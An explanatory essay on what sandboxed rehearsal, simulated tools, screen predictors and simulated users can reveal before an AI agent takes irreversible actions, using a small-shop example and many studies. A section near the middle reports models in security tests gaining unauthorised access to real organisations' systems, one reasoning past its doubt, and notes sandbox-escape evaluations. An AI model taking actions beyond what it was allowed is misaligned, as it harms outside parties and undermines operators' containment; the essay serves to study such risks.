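# What sandboxed simulation cannot predict about people and irreversible effects, and how uncertainty estimates, abstention and human approval respond

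## Sandboxes, simulated people and effects outside the sandbox

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, usually chosen by a large language model. For example, it can send an email itself instead of drafting one for a person to send, as a chatbot would. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so developers often have the agent try them first in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting real systems or people. How much the trial reveals depends on what the action affects. Developers can test a change to a spreadsheet on a copy that behaves like the original, but they can't copy the person who will read a message or the market in which a payment is made.

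### Agents and tool calls

The OECD's explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach their goals. A tool here is anything the model can operate through software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples.

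The model only produces text. A tool call is part of that text that names an operation and its inputs, such as a file to open, or a message and the address to send it to. A separate program, the harness, reads the request and carries it out. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness gives the model its instructions with earlier actions and their results, interprets the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context and starts again. Some tools run on the local machine. Others reach services that somebody else runs, such as an online calendar or a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and services.

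Because the model and the harness are separate, the agent's operator (the person or company running it) can choose where a request takes effect. The same instruction to delete a file can go to the real disk or to a copy. For example, Inspect, the testing framework of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model under test requests them, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. An evaluator can tighten the isolation by limiting the model's tools, separating the sandbox more firmly from its host machine, or cutting the sandbox's network connections to outside systems.

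Sandbox isolation can fail. Some of AISI's evaluations test whether an agent can escape, and Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn in the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that existing sandboxes may not hold highly capable agents.

The same white paper distinguishes the user from third parties. The user is the person the agent acts for, and a third party is anyone else the action affects, such as the recipient of a message.

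### Testing and rehearsal

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries actions and learns from the scores they earn), treats a sandbox as compulsory for any web agent that can take real actions. During training and testing, the agent explores and takes actions that its developers did not foresee. On a live site, it could press a real delete button thousands of times overnight. The guide therefore recommends that the agent learn first from logged records, then practise in a sandbox or against a mock back end (a stand-in for the site's servers), and then go through a dry run. Only the finished product runs on a live system.

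Mistakes also happen after release. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

An agent can use a sandbox in its daily work to rehearse an action, which means running the action there, or predicting its result, before deciding whether to take it for real. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, recommends that agents test dozens of actions in isolated simulations before choosing one, because editing a database, sending an email or charging a card changes the real world and errors may go unnoticed for days. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a puzzle. An agent in a sealed room can break a reinforced door or crawl through a narrow air vent, and it can't undo either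 choice. It can't tell by looking which would work, so it runs both options through a world model, a predictive model of its surroundings that operates separately from the real environment, and then commits to the vent.

Most agents that work in offices and shops have to deal with people. This makes their actions harder to rehearse than actions on an object such as a door, because people form opinions of the agent.

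### A shop with a late supplier

Suppose that an assistant works for the owner of a small shop, and that the shop's supplier is three weeks late with an order. The assistant can:

- (a) read the order history;
- (b) edit the stock spreadsheet;
- (c) send the supplier a message threatening to end the contract;
- (d) pay another supplier a non-refundable deposit of $2,000.

We can roughly sort these actions by the labels that services can attach to their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, and whether it interacts with an "open world" of external entities. Reading the order history is read-only, editing the spreadsheet can be destructive because it can overwrite data, and the threat and the deposit are open-world because both reach outsiders.

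These labels fit the threat badly, though. Sending a message adds to a mailbox and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly label the messaging tool non-destructive, even if a message ends a ten-year business relationship. The label doesn't cover what the supplier does after reading the message, which is where the harm occurs. To judge what rehearsal can show the owner, it is better to ask whether the sandbox would have to contain software, people, or the world beyond both.

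### Software state can be copied

An operator with access to a program's state, which is everything the program holds at a given moment, including its files, memory and running processes, can copy that state. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the chip company NVIDIA that clones an entire environment while it is running. The clones share memory until one of them writes to it, and the system then copies only the small block that changed. An agent can start several alternatives from the same point, compare them, and discard those that went wrong.

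Reading the order history and editing the spreadsheet depend mainly on this kind of state. Reading changes nothing, so it hardly needs simulating. For the edit, the assistant can copy the sheet, remove the late delivery from the stock figures, check that the reordering formulas still work, and delete the copy. If nobody has changed the original in the meantime, the real edit will give the same figures.

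This works only if the operator can access the state. Guo and colleagues point out in *Planarian* that the state of a remote service belongs to its provider, and an agent can observe or change it only through the provider's interface. The assistant can experiment on a separate branch of an online database if the provider supports branches. Otherwise it has only the live database.

An edit can also have effects outside the software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade agents' tool calls by how reversible they are and set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's intervention. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An edit to a private stock sheet can meet all three. But if the sheet feeds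 a web shop, and a customer orders ten lamps because it wrongly shows ten in stock, the customer will still expect ten lamps after the old figure is restored.

### People can only be modelled

An operator cannot save a supplier's state to disk as they could a program's. How the supplier responds to a threatening message depends on memories, moods and obligations to other customers, and the assistant has access to little of this. A sandbox can at best contain a model of the person, today usually a language model instructed to play the part.

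Ahmed and Khalil (2026) built such a model in *Memphis*. They first had an AI agent manage two human workers in Cairo over chat. The task was to buy parts and assemble desk lamps. They then used the records to build a simulation of the job, in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. The agent under test can connect only to this simulator and to the service that runs its own model, so nothing it writes reaches anyone in Cairo.

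A language model fills gaps differently each time. In one early trial, the simulated workers had no way to locate the client's address because they lacked internet access, so 14 completed lamps went undelivered. In another trial, they got there easily. Unlike a copied database, which returns the same rows to the same query, a simulated worker is consistent only if somebody makes it so. Ahmed and Khalil imposed some consistency by fixing a file of facts before each trial. They included whatever the real workers had seen, unchanged, and drew plausible values at random for things nobody had seen, such as the stock of other shops. Those values keep each trial consistent, but they remain guesses about Cairo that only further observation of the city could replace.

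The shop assistant has to predict two different kinds of response. One is the owner's later judgement of the assistant's choice. She may read the sent message that evening and object, "I would never have threatened them." The other is the supplier's reaction, which is an event in the business. The supplier might ship the goods at once, ignore the message, or believe the threat and end the contract first.

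The supplier's response can be good while the owner's reaction is bad, or the reverse. A hard line may get the goods delivered the next morning and still appall the owner, because she has known the supplier's family for years and does not do business that way. Or she may have wanted a hard line and lose the supplier because of it. The two predictions also draw on different evidence, since the owner's past messages and instructions help predict her reaction but are much less useful for predicting how a supplier under pressure will behave.

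The owner's view can also change with the outcome. If the assistant had described the threat to her in advance, she might have agreed to it, then disowned it once the supplier walked away. A prediction of her response must therefore specify when she responds and what she knows by then.

The assistant can also ask the owner before it acts, which is the idea behind human approval. Asking the supplier is not safe, because a question like "How would you react if we threatened to end the contract?" is already close to a threat.

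### The outside world can be neither copied in full nor reset

To predict whether the threat would bring the goods sooner, a sandbox would need to include the reason for the delay. The shipment may be stuck in a port during a strike, in which case no message to the supplier will move it. The supplier may have run out of cash, or may be serving a larger customer first. A simulation can assume any of these, but it cannot include every circumstance that affects the result, because nobody has a list of them.

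After a bad result, no one can return the world outside the sandbox to its earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work. The system restores deleted files and removes new ones within the agent's working folder, but it cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, similarly distinguishes reverting a fact in an agent's memory from undoing a payment or deletion that has already gone through.

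An external effect, then, is a change outside the systems that the agent's operator can save and restore. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a formal version, written with insurance in mind. It splits the state of the environment into an internal and an external part. A contract specifies what counts as external, such as financial ledgers, communications with third parties and legal commitments. An action bears a side effect if it passes two tests:

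1. Taking the action gives the next external state a different probability distribution from the one that doing nothing would give.
2. The agent cannot, on its own, reverse the difference freely and at once, within limits of time and cost that the contract sets.

The comparison with doing nothing matters in the shop because the supplier may be about to drop the account anyway. An assistant that blamed its message for every later loss would misjudge the message's effect.

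A rehearsal may reproduce little of an external effect, as the deposit shows. With a mock payment service, the assistant can check that the amount is right, the account number is valid and the request has the correct form. But the mock service moves no money, and it contains no information about whether the second supplier has the goods, will deliver them on time, or is honest. After the real payment, the owner has $2,000 less and no right to a refund. Restoring the assistant's files to the previous day would delete its record of the payment but would not reverse the payment.

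Although people are part of the outside world, predicting their reactions is a separate problem from dealing with those reactions once they happen. A better model of the supplier would improve the assistant's forecast, but even a perfect forecast would not remove the supplier's anger once the assistant had sent the message. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi note that a backup cannot undo a disclosure.

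| Action | Software the sandbox can copy | People it must model | Effects it can neither copy in full nor reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Read the order history | The order records | None | None, while the records stay with the assistant |
| (b) Edit the stock spreadsheet | The sheet and its formulas | The owner, if she might object to the change | None, until someone outside acts on the new figures |
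| (c) Threaten the supplier | The draft and the mailbox | The owner and the supplier | The supplier's knowledge of the threat, and the future of the contract |
| (d) Pay the deposit | The payment form | The owner and the second supplier | The $2,000 and the new commitment |

### Calibration

The assistant can observe a result when the sandbox holds a copy, but when it holds a model, the assistant can only predict the result, ideally with a probability, such as "there is an 80% chance that the owner would approve of this message." Checking whether such probabilities are accurate requires comparing many predictions with their outcomes, because a single approval or objection is compatible with 80%.

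Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should turn out correct. Perfect calibration extends this to every level of confidence, so that for each value p between 0 and 1,

P(the prediction is correct | its stated confidence is p) = p.

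If the assistant estimated an 80% chance that the owner would approve each of 100 messages, its confidence was about right if she approved 79 of them and too high if she approved 55.

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so it doesn't show which messages the shop owner will dislike. It also counts every miss equally. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines calibration as a match between the sum of the predictions and the number of events that occur, and points out that such a count is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event, which the shop owner does not. The assistant's calibration would be the same whether its twenty misjudged messages out of a hundred were all delivery reminders with a slightly stiff greeting or included the threat to the supplier.

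## What a rehearsal in a sandbox can establish

Developers can rehearse an agent's action in three main ways, which differ in how much real software they use. The agent can run the action on a copy of the system. A language model can simulate the tools' replies. Or a model can predict what the screen will show after each of several actions, so the agent can compare the predictions before acting.

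### Running the action on a copy

Software developers rehearsed changes long before AI agents existed. A staging environment is a second installation of a system, similar to the live one, where developers try a change before releasing it. A dry run goes through the steps of an operation and lists the changes it would make, without making them.

In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) apply the same idea as NVIDIA's cloning system to an agent's working folder. Each attempt gets a private view of the folder, so a coding agent can try three repairs side by side and run the project's tests on each. The first successful attempt writes its changes to the real folder, and the system invalidates the others because they started from files that are now out of date. Creating a private view takes less than 350 microseconds, however large the folder is.

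This rehearsal runs the real program in the branch, so it catches faults that appear when code runs, such as a broken formula or a missing file. It also records side effects the agent didn't plan. Wang and Zheng point out that the coding agent Claude Code takes snapshots of individual files, which miss changes made by shell commands such as a package installation. A branch of the whole file system includes those changes.

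A copy can still behave differently from the live system because time has passed and other people may have changed the data. Wang and Zheng prevent such changes by making the original read-only while branches exist. That works for a folder on one machine, but a shop can't stop taking orders while its assistant tests actions on a copy.

The copy may also be incomplete. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes a database. An operator who copies only the database won't see most of these effects, and the rehearsal may call the real outside services.

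### A language model in place of the tools

Operators often can't copy a service into a sandbox because it belongs to someone else. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to simulate the tools instead. When the agent calls a banking tool, for instance, the model writes a plausible reply based on the tool's description. Developers can then look for dangerous behaviour without building the tool or risking real money.

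Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, use the same idea to let an agent correct its plan before it touches real tools. Each attempt goes through four stages:

1. Fixed rules check that the tool exists and that its inputs have the right type. A helper model then checks whether the inputs make sense. A stock-price tool that expects a ticker such as AAPL, for example, should not receive "Apple Inc."
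2. A model writes the tool's reply.
3. A model updates a short summary of the situation, for example from three apples in the shopping cart to two.
4. A judge model compares the summary with a checklist that it drew up from the user's request.

If an attempt misses something on the checklist, the agent gets this feedback and tries again from the original state. Once an attempt passes, the agent receives the successful plan as guidance and does the task with the real tools.

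Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from rehearsal on τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Rehearsal raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54.2% to 60.7% and GPT-5.5's from 85.5% to 87.9%. It eliminated roughly 15% of each model's failures, but GPT-5.5 gained fewer percentage points because it had fewer failures to begin with.

The first stage caught every malformed input, but only 63% to 71% of inputs that had the right form and the wrong meaning. Most of the benefit came from the judge. On another set of tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.0% alone, 61.5% with the system but without the judge's feedback, and 72.0% with the full system. This rehearsal therefore mainly catches plans that don't do what the user asked, such as one that creates a folder beside another folder instead of inside it.

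The simulated tools are much less reliable on details. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to predict a tool's reply to a call and every change the call would make to the stored data. They gave the models the data, the call and the tool's code, which should have been enough, and compared the predictions with the results of running the code. The models predicted the resulting data correctly in 99–100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10–23% when it changed something. Letting them reason first raised the lower range to only 19–25%. In a larger set of examples, accuracy fell sharply with the number of changes, from 53–81% for one change to 1–6% for five.

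Under this strict scoring, a single wrong timestamp counts as a failure, even though no model can predict the exact time at which the tool will run. But some of the errors would mislead any agent. One call recorded three wildlife sightings more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, and three other models rejected valid latitudes. The tool's code contained no rule that justified either rejection.

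A simulated reply can also be right when the data behind it are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that, in calls with three or more changes that the models had mispredicted, four of the models still produced the correct reply word for word 50% to 64% of the time. An agent that reads only the replies would miss the error and rehearse its next step from a state that the real system would not be in.

These results are compatible with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, because a rough summary is enough to reveal a forgotten step, though not when the exact contents of a hidden database matter, as with an airline's bookings. On τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the read-only tools for real and simulated only those that change something. Another remedy is to write a program that imitates the service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares such programs with the real tools, starting both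 from the same state. The programs reproduce the service's own error codes, while the baseline method gives generic error messages. Their replies also score about three times as high as the baseline's on two measures of textual similarity.

### Predicting the next screen

An agent that works through a browser sees pages instead of tool replies. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what each possible action would do to the page. The agent first lists a few candidate actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each of the rest, the model describes the change that the action would cause. GPT-4o then rates the predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages the ratings over several predictions, takes the action with the highest average, looks at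 the real page that follows and starts again. On page o, it therefore takes the action a that maximises

score(sim(o, a)),

where sim is the prediction and score is the average rating. An agent shopping for a disk might compare clicking "Office Products" with clicking "Electronics" and choose the second without opening either page.

WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on websites the researchers hosted themselves. On two sets of live sites, it raised the rate from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. Each live set had only about a hundred tasks, so the last gain amounts to about five tasks. Prediction seems to account for most of the improvement, because only a small gain remained when Gu and colleagues removed it and had the model rate the candidate actions directly.

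On the self-hosted sites, an agent that actually tried the actions and reset the site after each dead end did slightly better than WebDreamer, at 26.2%. But it took four to five times as long, and an agent can't reset a live site. WebDreamer's gain shrank when it predicted two or three steps ahead, because the model simulated clicks on things that weren't on the predicted page.

Later systems differ mainly in what they predict. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) lists short texts, sketches, screenshots and web code that a browser can display as the things systems predict, and argues that reconstructing a whole screen is more work than choosing an action requires. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on recorded sessions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The predictor first describes what will change and then draws the next screenshot.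 In one example, the agent had to protect a workbook with a password, and the predicted screens showed that only one of the buttons it was considering led to password protection. Predictions also help an agent avoid repeatedly choosing actions that return it to the same screen.

The measured benefit was again modest, with GPT-4o's task score rising from 0.456 to 0.472. The drawn text was also unreliable. In Excel screens, it scored 0.71 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well it matched the real text. Such a picture can show an agent that a menu will open, but it isn't accurate enough to read stock figures from. *SeerGuard* (2026) instead uses prediction to stop unsafe actions on a phone before they run.

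All these predictors are limited because a screen doesn't show everything that determines the next one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes the same problem with tool calls, which change data that the agent can't see. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) measures the problem with 800 pairs of situations on Android phones. In each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but something hidden differs, such as the text on the clipboard, so pasting gives different results. Two predictors that saw only the screen never got both halves of a pair right, because they had no information that could tell the halves apart. When another model worked out the hidden state from the agent's earlier steps, the predictors got about 80% of the pairs right.

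The effect on ordinary tasks was smaller. On AndroidWorld, a general test of phone agents, GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% of tasks alone, 58.6% with a predictor and 60.3% when the predictor also had the hidden state. Each task counts for almost a percentage point, so the predictor and the hidden state each added only two or three completed tasks.

### What a pass and a failure show

A failure in rehearsal is evidence of a fault. A success is evidence only about the states and responses that the sandbox contained. How strong the evidence is depends on how often sound and faulty actions pass. The odds that an action is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

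odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | faulty).

Zhang and colleagues had the judge use simulated tools to assess GPT-4o plans that an independent checker had already marked as right or wrong. The judge passed 91.3% of the right plans and 12.5% of the wrong ones. Without the judge, GPT-4o gets 61% of these tasks right. At these rates, out of every 100 plans, the judge would pass about 56 of the 61 right ones and 5 of the 39 wrong ones. A pass therefore raises the probability that a plan is right from 61% to about 92%, while a plan that fails has about an 87% probability of being wrong.

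The five good plans that fail are a reason to investigate a failure before blaming the action. The simulator may have applied a rule that doesn't exist, or the copy may be out of date. With real tools, the same judge passed 96.7% of the good plans, so most of the false alarms came from the simulation. An agent that drops every action that fails in rehearsal will lose some that would have worked.

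A pass in the sandbox applies to the real action only if the sandbox included the real state and responses and handled them as the real system would. Even then, the pass covers only the results that somebody checked. Repeating the rehearsal doesn't help if every run leaves out the same circumstance. If the sandbox lacks whatever would make an action harmful, harmful and harmless actions pass equally often, so the ratio in the formula is 1 and the pass doesn't change the odds.

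### The four actions in the shop

Action (a), reading the order history, needs no rehearsal, and a language model playing the order system would have to invent the orders.

The assistant should test action (b), the spreadsheet edit, on a copy first. If the reordering formula returns an error there, the edit is very probably at fault, and the owner has lost nothing. If the formula works, she knows only that it works for the figures now in the sheet. A formula that divides by the current stock would work today but fail when something sells out. The assistant can catch this by also testing a copy with the stock set to zero. Having a language model predict the effects of the edit would be a poor substitute for testing it on a copy. Removing one delivery can change the stock figure, the total, the reorder date and more, and Liu and colleagues found that models rarely predict so many changes correctly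 at once.

For action (c), the threat to the supplier, a rehearsal can catch clerical errors such as a wrong address or someone else's contract number. But a test mailbox accepts a ruinous threat as readily as a polite reminder, so the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence about how the supplier will react. A screen predictor would correctly show the message in the "Sent" folder, but that isn't evidence about the reaction either. The operator could add a model of the supplier, or a simulated user in the owner's place, but a pass would then be informative only to the extent that the model resembles the person.

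A sandbox can test part of action (d), the deposit. The assistant can try the payment form on a mock service and check, on a copy of the shop's accounts, whether paying $2,000 leaves enough for the rent. Passing these tests is no evidence that the goods will arrive. If a language model simulates the bank, the rehearsal can also fail wrongly, because the model may invent a daily limit and refuse a payment that the real bank would accept.

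### When the sandbox is not closed

A rehearsal can itself do harm if the sandbox has an unknown connection to the outside. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

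In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. Another stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against using three incidents to draw firm conclusions about how the models compare. The incidents do show that telling an agent it is in a sandbox doesn't isolate it. Doing so can even add to the danger, because the agent may then do things it would otherwise avoid.

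The same could happen in the shop on a smaller scale. If the assistant's test mailbox still forwards to real addresses, a threat sent in rehearsal will reach a real person. Anthropic says that precautions such as checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs during it could have helped. The owner could check the email route by having the assistant send a harmless message from the test mailbox to her own address. If the message arrives, the sandbox can still send email to real people.

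## Predicting how the user will respond

A test mailbox can't show whether the shop owner will approve of a threat to her supplier, but a simulated user, a language model that plays her part, might. Simulated users are fast and cheap, but they are useful as evidence only if they respond as people do. Several research groups have given the same tasks to simulated and real users.

### Simulated and real customers

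In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with people. They recruited 451 US residents to act out a customer's situation, such as returning an air purifier, in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the participant rated the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play the customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

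Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator's likeness to people in an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four scores cover behaviour: style, the flow of information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

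The score is 100 when the two values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent's conversations with people match the ratings those people gave.

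The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another. The simulators differed from people in all four kinds of behaviour:

- **Style:** People were terse. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o.
- **Information:** People often gave details only when the agent asked. One participant answered a request for a name and postcode with just "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, mentioned that it had no order number, and finished in three turns instead of eight.
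- **Clarification:** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, did so in only 3.0%, but used words like "definitely" ten times as often as people.
- **Reactions to errors:** People complained or repeated themselves, while many simulators politely tried something else. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help. This measure is rough, because it counts words such as "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

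These differences make the test easier for the agent. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The ratings matter more to the shop owner than the style, because they are closer to the judgement she will make when she reads the sent message. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It also overestimated how likely people were to use the agent again.

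τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the correct one, was no better a guide to users' opinions. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A rehearsal can therefore end with exactly the right records and still leave the user dissatisfied. The participants were acting, though, and people with their own money or plans at stake might judge differently.

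### Why simulation errs in both directions

Simulated users don't always make an agent look better, and its score can depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could report a gain of almost 9 points by changing only the simulated customer.

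Seshadri and colleagues first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in these 18 tasks. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation.

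Customers' own mistakes probably explain the lower rate on the moderately difficult tasks. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 in simulation. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but for only 40.0% of those in simulation. Real customers misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. Simulated customers follow instructions more precisely, so tasks that depend on a precise customer look easier in simulation than they are.

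The better results on the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent could probably complete some of the tasks in the 0% group occasionally, and would have done better on them in any new trial. Varied wording may also have helped. A model that plays the same customer five times may phrase the request similarly each time and lead the agent into the same mistake, while a group of people will phrase it in many ways, some of which work.

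Chance doesn't easily explain the drop on the moderate tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.8% of all retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so tasks that happened to score 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher the next time. But each group contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of either gap.

The errors also depended on who the real users were. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The 18 tasks average 50% in simulation by design, so the simulation was about right overall for speakers of the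 standard dialect but overestimated success by about 10 points for AAVE speakers.

The difference in success remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Because dialect and race coincided in the sample, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from dialect itself.

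Simple instructions to the simulator don't reliably fix these errors. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but grew by 2.4 for speakers of the standard dialect. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its likeness index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

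### Simulated and real patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found a larger gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so these models are several generations old.

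When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

Part of the problem was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. Participants were also poor at picking out the right suggestions. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but about two thirds of all their suggestions were wrong.

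The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models as the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. In a line fitted through the scenarios' results, a slope of 1 would mean that each extra percentage point in simulation went with an extra point among people. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship, and those for choosing what to do were between 0.20 and 0.33. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

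Newer models probably know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would help their users. The same difficulty could arise in the shop if the assistant tested an explanation of the threat on a simulated owner. The simulated owner would process every line, but the real owner might read the first sentence between two customers and miss the part about ending the contract.

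### Modelling one particular person

The customers and patients in these tests represent types of people, but the shop assistant has to predict one woman, and it may have years of her messages. A digital twin is a model that uses data about one person to answer as that person would.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, taken from an existing dataset. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

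For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that differences between the twins perfectly matched differences between the people, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average was 0.197. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party, reached 0.145.

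Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748 and the demographic model 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

Twins can rank people more accurately without predicting each person's rating more accurately. Suppose two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic model predicts 3 for both and is one point off each time. The twins predict 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time, but they correctly show which person feels it more. Twins like these might therefore help identify which of a hundred shop owners would mind a threat most, but they would help much less in predicting whether a particular owner would mind it.

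The twins' errors also followed patterns. Their answers were closer to the demographic model's than to those of the people they represented, and varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the real participants' did. They were also more favorable to hiring by algorithm, so a twin of the shop owner might be too tolerant of what an AI assistant does in her name.

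In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got better results by using interviews. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model then used each person's transcript to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The researchers first used GPT-4o and later rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5.

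Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a participant's survey answer 60.4% of the time from demographic facts alone, 69.4% from the interview, and 72.8% from the interview and the participant's answers to other survey questions. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time.

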